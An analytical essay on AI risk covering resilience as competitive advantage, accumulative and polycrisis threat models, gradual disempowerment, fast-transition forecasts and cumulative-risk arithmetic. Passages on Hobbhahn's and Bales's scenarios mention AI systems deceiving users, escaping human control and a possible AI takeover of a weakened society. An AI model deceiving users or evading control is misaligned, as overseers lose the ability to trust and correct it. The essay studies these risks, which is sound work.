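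One firm's mistake can be expensive for many others. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair them by hand. The estimated cost was over $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. AI did not cause that failure, but Jackson thinks a misbehaving AI agent could do damage that spreads through connected firms in a similar way.

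Most discussion of an AI race is about a sprint to build advanced AI first. Jackson, building on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, adds a marathon that starts when the sprint ends, in which countries put AI to use and its benefits accumulate over years. Success in the marathon depends on net benefit, the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. American, Chinese and European AI strategies all mention risks, but Jackson finds that none of them treats managing those risks well as a competitive advantage over other countries.

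Suppose Country A starts using advanced AI today, gaining $100 billion a year and losing $90 billion to incidents, which leaves $10 billion. Country B starts four years later and gains the same amount, but better backups and stricter limits on agents make its losses 5% lower, the same advantage Jackson uses in an illustration. B loses $85.5 billion a year and keeps $14.5 billion. Ten years from today, A has accumulated $100 billion and B $87 billion. After thirteen years, A has $130 billion and B has $130.5 billion, and B's lead grows from then on.

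The time from A's start until B overtakes it is the head start multiplied by B's yearly net benefit and divided by the difference between the two countries' yearly net benefits. Here that is 4 × 14.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 12.9 years. The result depends heavily on how large the losses are. The table below applies the same 5% advantage and four-year delay to the four scenarios that Jackson places between extreme abundance and human extinction, with both countries still gaining $100 billion a year.

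| Jackson's scenario | What AI incidents are like | A's yearly losses (invented) | When B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Mostly small and local; large ones are rare | $20 billion | After 324 years |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent, with some cascading failures | $90 billion | After about 13 years |
| Small net cost | Frequent and disruptive, spreading across industries and sometimes borders | $105 billion | B is ahead from the start |
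| Significant net cost | Close to catastrophic, worldwide | $200 billion | B is ahead from the start, but loses $90 billion a year once it adopts AI |

Resilience is a powerful competitive advantage in the middle of this range. When incidents do little damage, a 5% reduction in losses matters far less than a four-year head start. When they are ruinous, a 5% reduction isn't enough to save anyone, and B would do better not to adopt AI at all. Even that might not protect B, since Jackson expects countries in the worst scenario to suffer repeatedly from incidents that others cause.

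Damage from other countries can also delay B's recovery in milder cases. If A's accidents cost B $10 billion a year during the four years before B has its own AI, B would need almost 22 years to overtake, instead of 13, in the scenario with a small net benefit. Jackson acknowledges this kind of debt but points out that late adopters can learn from the leader's mistakes. Countries that never joined the sprint also have no development costs to pay off.

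A more serious problem is that the illustration keeps benefits and losses constant. Suppose instead that each country's benefits grow by 2% a year from the time it adopts AI, while losses stay the same. When B starts, A already gains about $108 billion a year, compared with B's $100 billion. That gap is larger than the $4.5 billion B saves on accidents, and it keeps growing, so B never catches up. People who expect a decisive transition think an early lead will grow in roughly this way, only much faster. Jackson deliberately sets aside futures in which the first country gains a massive, durable advantage. The marathon is therefore a good argument if leads fade, but it doesn't establish whether they will.

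The practical advice is easier to defend, because much of it is cheap to follow and useful in many futures. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and looks for firebreaks that would keep a small one from spreading. A firm could cap how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces a few unwanted deliveries instead of thousands. A power company could pay extra to keep the ability to run its grid manually.

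Governments need to prepare for other measures. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but local officials may not know whether they can legally cut off a data centre running an AI agent that is disrupting the water supply. The centre may also be running programs for hundreds of other customers, perhaps including a hospital. RAND found in crisis exercises that responders might be unable to work out in time what to shut down.

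Competition won't necessarily produce these firebreaks, even if they would greatly benefit a country. Jackson recalls that in the years after the terrorist attacks of 2001, researchers feared firms would not invest in protection if a careless neighbour could still bring them down. Similarly, a bank that limits its own AI agents still suffers when a supplier's agents fail, so it may decide that the limits aren't worthwhile. Industry agreements, insurance conditions or regulation would have to make them worthwhile, and somebody would have to keep enforcing those rules.

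### If AI is not a normal technology

The comparison with electricity helps least with misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan grant this and base their case on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, and the tools strengthened security. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. For biology, they point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These defences work only if governments put them in place before somebody attempts an attack.

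The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the original essay and agrees that the economy so far looks much as the essay predicts. He is more worried about AI that builds better AI, and cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this begins by 2028. Thompson contrasts such AI with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that AI develops dangerous capabilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

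Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such rules would keep expanding as capabilities advanced. They ask whether supporters would also restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release, or limit researchers' movement between countries. Resilience can reduce harm wherever it comes from. Their earlier companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that powerful technologies usually have unpredictable effects. For example, harm from chatbot companions surprised most observers, while some widely predicted dangers, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised.

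But Thompson's objection is about unexpected capabilities, and these examples only show how people use a technology. Regulators can watch how people use chatbots and respond over several years. If a model unexpectedly proves able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, they may have only a few months to respond before similar models are freely available. Resilience still helps against stronger versions of familiar attacks, since offline backups protect a hospital no matter who wrote the malware, but it helps much less against attacks nobody has thought of.

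A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology, not the technology itself. A change could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. The critique also says that some of the original essay's claims have already failed. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed how much of an AI product people still had to code by hand, but a year later Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was writing about 90% of its own code. They had also expected AI to far surpass humans at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in geometry. These developments count against the essay's view of what AI can do more than its view of how fast society changes. The critique accepts that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that AI will make the labour market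 unrecognisable by 2035.

It also accepts that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, though for other reasons. Better incident reporting and stronger hospital security are worth having whether or not AI resembles electricity. The disagreement matters much more for open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour as long as governments stay ready to change course. Changing course is harder with these models than with reporting rules, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

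## The case that accumulated damage is the main danger

In Jackson's comparison of two countries, accidents cost money every year but leave each country as able to cope with them as before. Some writers doubt that this would last, because they expect AI's harms to wear down the institutions that deal with them. A society could then survive a cyberattack, a wave of layoffs or a disinformation campaign alone, but fail if it faced all three.

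### From small disruptions to a triggering event

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from many AI systems, and each spreads through only some parts of society. Society may partly recover between them, but it becomes more fragile overall.

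The causal path has four stages. It starts with a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads to connected systems, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a financial market. Next it grows, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects reinforce their cause. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Finally the system reaches a tipping point, where a small change causes a sudden, large one.

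Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs, and fabricated videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, riots follow, and public distrust makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

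The trigger in this story, a loss of power across three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the damage of the preceding years.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear nonproliferation. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh instead recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Sharing matters because a labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency might each see a manageable problem when the combination is dangerous.

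### When repeated shocks add up to collapse

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers helps show the assumptions behind accumulation. Suppose a society has 100 points of capacity for running services and handling emergencies. Each shock removes 10 points, and the society recovers half of any loss in two years.

If shocks come every five years, the first loss has shrunk to about 2 points by the time the second shock hits, and the loss just after a shock eventually settles near 12 points. If shocks come every year, the society regains about 29% of its loss before the next one, and the loss just after a shock settles near 34 points. In general, this loss settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/2)), where T is the number of years between shocks.

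Yearly shocks keep this society weak but never destroy it, because the more it has lost, the more points it regains each year. Its losses grow only until each year's recovery equals that year's damage.

An unusually large shock is still more dangerous to a society weakened by earlier ones. Suppose essential services fail once the loss reaches 40 points. A society with yearly shocks is already down 24 points just before each one, so a 16-point shock is enough to cause failure. If the shocks come five years apart, failure takes a 38-point shock. A fairly modest shock could therefore bring down a society that could once have withstood it.

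Ordinary 10-point shocks can cause collapse by themselves only if damage also slows recovery. Kasirzadeh assumes something like this, writing that a system's capacity to correct itself diminishes as impacts accumulate. In the table below, the time needed to recover half of a loss starts at two years and increases with the size of the loss just after each shock.

| Effect of damage on recovery | Loss with shocks every five years | Loss with yearly shocks |
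|---|---|---|
| None | Settles near 12 points | Settles near 34 points |
| Three months longer for every 10 points lost | Settles near 13 points | Settles near 53 points |
| One year longer for every 10 points lost | Settles near 16 points | Keeps growing and passes 100 at the 18th shock |

In the last row, the society regains at most about 7 points a year, while each yearly shock removes 10. The same society copes well when shocks come five years apart. Collapse depends on both how often shocks come and how strongly damage slows recovery. An estimate of that slowing would need to come from evidence on real long-running emergencies.

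Even this collapse need not be permanent. If the shocks stopped when the loss reached 100 points, the society would regain half its capacity in 12 years. The collapse would be permanent only if we also assume that recovery stops below some level of capacity.

### Why damage might slow recovery

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives some reasons to expect slower recovery. A polycrisis is a set of crises whose interaction does more harm than the same crises would do separately. Bales starts from three assumptions that rule out the usual takeover story, at least at first:

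- No single actor dominates the world in the coming decades.
- Change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents become common, but none pursues its goals without limit, like an imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips.

The argument then has three steps. First, AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. Second, these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately. Third, the combined damage could be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The argument depends most on the second step, which Bales supports mainly by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to respond to others.

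The most direct way is exhaustion, because every emergency uses up staff, money and attention that another may need. At the peak of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health service had little capacity left for anything else. Frequent disasters can also cause disaster fatigue, in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well, so society uses even the resources it has poorly. That would lengthen the recovery time in the calculation above.

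Inequality could have a similar effect. Drawing on research into past societies, Bales describes how rising inequality makes more people want to join the elite, both to escape relative poverty and to share the elite's power. Those who can't get in may try to overthrow it, with support from a wider public that feels left behind. The resulting unrest makes governing harder. If AI had caused the inequality, the unrest would weaken the government just when it needed to retrain workers and raise new taxes.

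Rich people may not feel much of the damage. A public hospital's closure matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less inside a gated community. Rich people could therefore have less reason than others to fix these problems, even though they have more power to do so.

Some interactions would help. A dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, as Bales acknowledges in a footnote. Bales sets such cases aside because the paper is about how things could go badly wrong, so it doesn't show whether harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones.

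Bales drops the three starting assumptions when explaining how a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. Power could become so concentrated that a few governments or companies kept it indefinitely. Competition could also push organisations to hand most decisions to AI systems, which might pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Finally, accumulated damage could make a decisive event possible, because an AI takeover might succeed in a weakened society where it would otherwise have failed. Even a moderately capable AI might manage it if a few AI systems already ran much of the government and people could no longer agree on what was happening.

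### Losing influence without a disaster

People could also lose control of their future without any emergency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't function without people. If AI could do what people now do for them, these institutions might keep functioning but no longer serve human interests.

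Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Firms need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI systems replaced most workers, households would have less wage income to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what households want. People might still be richer than today, from investments or government payments, but have little influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and some people would struggle to afford necessities.

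States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The loyal machines that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could replace the soldiers, and AI companies could pay most of the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so have less need to attend to their citizens.

Culture has depended on people to spread it. Harmful ideologies have often lasted a long time, but communities that adopted very destructive ones tended to fail, which limited the damage. AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help, so even an ideology that ruined its followers might survive.

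Relying on the state to correct the harm AI does to the economy or culture can give the state more power over citizens. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to strike. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made propaganda gains more control over what citizens can read and say.

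Companies that profit from replacing people could also use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People can lose influence without any AI system plotting against them. A firm may have good reasons to automate to keep up with its competitors, and a government may have good reasons to automate its army to keep up with its rivals, but people still lose influence over both.

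This could begin well before AI can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could drift away from what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point, because people's values shape how they vote and regulate the economy.

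Repeated shocks could make this decline harder to notice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rushing emergency relief to industries in visible trouble but don't address the slow loss of people's economic role. In the thirty-year illustration, a government might get the hospitals running again in year 2, find money for laid-off accountants in year 9, and count both as successes without ever asking how much influence those accountants still had.

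Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's influence, for example by measuring what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around them grows as AI becomes more profitable. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

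### Many crises in a few years

Damage could accumulate over years rather than decades. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, an early 2025 essay by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives six months to three years after AI that transforms the economy. In this scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another, so none can slow down without losing its place. Safety methods work well enough that companies keep using their systems, despite regular accidents and attempts by the systems to deceive users.

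Five dangers then become serious at about the same time. Countries might go to war over AI, someone might use it to create a pandemic, a company might seize power, a country might seize power, or an AI might escape human control. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the tension of the Cold War and the confusion at the start of the First World War combined. Everyone acts understandably given their incentives and the lack of time, but at least one of the dangers still ends in irreversible catastrophe.

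Recovery speed barely matters here because governments have no time to recover. In the earlier calculation, five 10-point shocks in quick succession would set a healthy society back nearly 50 points, more than yearly shocks ever would at the normal recovery speed. Preparations therefore have to be in place beforehand. Hobbhahn recommends a form of triage, with more people concentrating on work that could reduce the risk within a year. One commenter wrote that a planned emergency response team was never set up after a promised grant didn't arrive and other funders declined to provide $200,000 to $500,000.

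Another commenter objected that an earlier accident would probably kill enough people to make governments act. Dozens of deaths might be enough, though the number could vary by country, since French voters have tolerated the risks of nuclear power much more than German or Italian voters. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life might seem small compared with AI's benefits by then. The essay presents accumulated damage as the typical way a catastrophe might happen, not as the most likely future, and Hobbhahn considers it plausible that AI development goes very well.

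### Learning, resistance and the burden of proof

None of these arguments shows how likely accumulated damage is to end in catastrophe. Bales acknowledges this and compares the exercise to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without expecting it to. The possibility of catastrophe is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough for a government to decide how to divide its budget between hospital backups and research on controlling superintelligence. Kasirzadeh goes a little further and sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that doesn't show the two are equally likely.

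Permanence is especially hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evidence that a disaster would be severe, or even last for generations, doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. The paper separates the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards. If, for illustration, the first is 20% and the second is 90%, the chance of a catastrophe that ends in permanent loss is 0.20 × (1 − 0.90), or 2%. The chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has to be added separately. If that were 3%, the total chance of permanent loss would be 5%, with most of it coming from gradual disempowerment.

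Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, which gives some reason to expect recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast damage can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because it didn't end in worldwide collapse. Another objection is that accumulation is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring and computer simulations. Those simulations would need good data on how damage affects recovery time, because the result of the calculation above depended so much on it.

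A broader criticism is that people in these scenarios are too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would limit them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier ones did. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections might absorb job losses better, while China's government could control how fast AI spreads.

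The criticism is partly overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for citizens who resist surveillance. Resistance also isn't always stabilising. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI, or even over the prospect of more powerful AI, could cause some of the most serious disruptions. A strike might win protections that last for decades, or it might set off the kind of unrest that Bales worries about. Differences between countries also offer limited protection. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which restrict AI to protect people's influence could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have the least power.

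AI could also help with the repairs. Bales mentions that it might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, or increase governments' capacity, but leaves both possibilities out of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a gradual risk gives people time to understand it, and that they could use powerful AI to respond, provided the AI isn't severely misaligned. A related hope is that the state, the economy or culture will correct the others. Kulveit's essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers that each correction is reasonable, but all three systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

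That answer is much stronger for political influence than for public services. An AI system that repairs a hospital's software shortens the hospital's recovery even if its patients have lost their jobs and most of their political power. But AI advice on how to restore the patients' influence helps only if those who hold power are willing to give some up.

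## How long the instability may last and whether length adds danger

In a year or two, an AI company can build a system that does accountants' work, but the accountants, their employers and the colleges that train them may need decades to adjust. How long the instability lasts therefore depends on how long AI keeps improving quickly and how long everyone else takes to adjust. Recent evidence on AI progress suggests that some of the largest improvements may come within a few years, while evidence on past technologies suggests that the adjustment will take much longer.

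### Forecasts of a transition by 2028

The *AI 2027* team sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

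Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI assistance alone speeds progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

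| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend reported estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers' work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the team's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

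The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since much of the evidence comes from one company. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models.

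Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth asking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested this kind of judgement by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The speed-up might also be a one-off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose similarly only in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same gain from the same training method a year later. If so, Anthropic's progress would stay fast but not keep accelerating, and extrapolating a straight line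 would predict it better than assuming a feedback loop.

A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for models going back to 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

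gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for this too in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A measure that missed most of that progress could exaggerate current progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break in trend. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole has.

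### How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

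The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but it reached 94% by September.

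Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their record is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but not forecasts of slow economic effects.

The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have also changed considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed the dates and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. By November, the team had to explain a speed-up that even its most aggressive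 model had given less than a 4% chance.

The team deserves some credit for revising openly, but a forecast that moves this much in three months could move back. METR's *Notes* include a simpler model from February 2026, based on the same team's work, in which AI research reaches 99% automation in about 2032. The gap between 2027 and 2032 matters much more to someone trying to solve alignment in time than to someone setting up a regulator that has to work until 2055, since either date comes early in the regulator's life.

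None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of the instability. A Superhuman AI Researcher would end it only if someone used the resulting systems to gain lasting control or to make the world much safer. Otherwise, its arrival would start a new series of shocks.

### Why the effects lag behind

AI has advanced fastest in practical use in software, but even there much of the gain does not reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

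Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and planning, reviewing, testing and talking to customers are the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes about 77% as long, so a team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more unless the other work also got faster.

AI coding also yields less than it appears to because some of the code isn't good enough. According to METR's notes, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated tests. According to another note, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, this implied that AI had made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

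These bottlenecks could disappear if AI learns to plan and review as well as it codes. The study by Demirer and colleagues covers a single point in time, so we have to look at older technologies to estimate whether the gap will last three years or thirty.

The economic historian Paul David measured the spread of electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, 17 years after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%. AI may spread faster, because factories had to wait for old steam engines to wear out, whereas a firm can switch to a new AI model in an afternoon.

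British industrialisation shows a different kind of lag, in which a technology spreads but most people see little of the gain. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that new machinery raised the demand for capital, and profits had to grow to pay for it. Once enough capital had accumulated, wages caught up.

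A weaver born in 1780 would have been 60 by then. Historians disagree about the wage figures, and some estimates show workers gaining sooner, so we shouldn't treat 60 years as a fixed length. Allen's mechanism also may not apply to AI, because it depends on workers remaining necessary. If AI could replace them entirely, wages might never catch up, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The pause is better evidence that economic growth and widespread hardship can coexist for decades than it is of how long a similar period would last.

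AI capabilities can therefore advance quickly while society adjusts slowly. An AI company can reorganise its own research within weeks, while a school system has to retrain teachers, rewrite exams and persuade parents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI research does. Understanding a technology and deciding what to do about it already takes years, and AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain. They add that adjustment could speed up too, for example if rapid progress drew politicians' attention or AI became good at forecasting.

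Rapid AI progress and slow adjustment can together be harder on institutions than either would be alone. Suppose a labour ministry needs 12 years to deal with each important new capability, from the first studies to a working programme. If such a capability arrives every four years, the ministry has three adjustments under way at any time. If one arrives every six months, it has 24. The instability could also outlast the progress that caused it. If AI stopped improving in 2030, the ministry would still be adjusting until 2042.

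### Adding up the risk year by year

A longer period gives catastrophe more chances to happen. Suppose a society has a probability p each year of suffering a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Its chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, so its total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an annual risk of 0.5%, the total is about 18% over 40 years. This is slightly less than 40 × 0.5% = 20%, because a society can suffer such a catastrophe only once.

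The annual risk is unlikely to stay the same for 40 years. The table below compares three possibilities, starting from an illustrative annual risk of 0.5%.

| Annual risk | Total after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Falls by 5% each year | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Rises by 5% each year | 6% | 15% | 46% |

If the annual risk starts at 0.5% and each year's risk is 95% of the last, it falls to 0.475% and then to about 0.451%. The total risk never reaches 10%, even if the period goes on forever. Eighty years of this falling risk are slightly safer than 20 years of a constant 0.5% risk. In the long run, whether the annual risk rises or falls matters more than the number of years.

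A single transition with a 10% risk is safer than 40 years at a constant 0.5% and more dangerous than 40 years of falling risk. The constant case would be as safe as the transition if its annual risk were about 0.26%, or one in 380. Nobody can currently measure the risk of permanent catastrophe this precisely, so the comparison mainly shows what people would need to believe to consider either path safer.

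It also makes the disagreement about recovery more concrete. Someone who thinks institutions learn from each shock, as the internet's defenders did, is arguing for the second row. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis resembles the third, because every shock leaves society less able to survive the next. The two rows differ by only about two percentage points after 10 years, which is too little to detect from experience, but by almost 40 points after 40 years.

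Uncertainty about the annual risk, p, also changes the total risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that p is zero and a 50% chance that it is 1%. The average is still 0.5%, but the total risk over 40 years is 17% instead of 18%, because all the danger lies in one of the two cases. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that p is zero, lowering the chance that it is 1% from 50% to 45%.

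### Recurring risk and hopes for a long future

Ord and others consider existential risk important largely because humanity could have an enormous future to lose. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high recurring risk undermines this reasoning, because humanity probably doesn't have an enormous future if it faces great danger every century.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value and the same risk, r. The expected number of centuries ahead is then (1 − r) ÷ r, which is four if the risk is 20% per century. The same formula applied to years gives an expected 199 years for a constant annual risk of 0.5%.

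Suppose we could reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving all later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century would rise by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which adds up to v ÷ r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, so the gain doesn't depend on how high the risk was. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, because humanity would face the same risk again in the next century.

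The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the danger is high now because humanity has gained powerful technology before learning to manage it, but it will fall sharply if we get through. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards, the expected future is 8,000 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Getting through this century is then worth a great deal.

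The reply works only if risk falls both far and early. If the later risk were 1% per century, the expected future would be only 80 centuries. A long dangerous period would also remove most of the expected value of the safer period after it. If risk fell to 0.01% per century, but only after ten centuries at 20%, the expected future would be about 1,080 centuries, and after 20 such centuries it would be about 120.

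Thorstad doubts the common reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but they would probably come too late to help against the dangers people worry about most, and might not protect anyone from a hostile AI. Greater wisdom would help too, but it isn't clear why wisdom should grow so much so soon. Believers in a decisive transition could argue that risk would be low afterwards because an aligned superintelligence could prevent wars and engineered pandemics, but they would also have to show that the superintelligence would remain safe for thousands of centuries.

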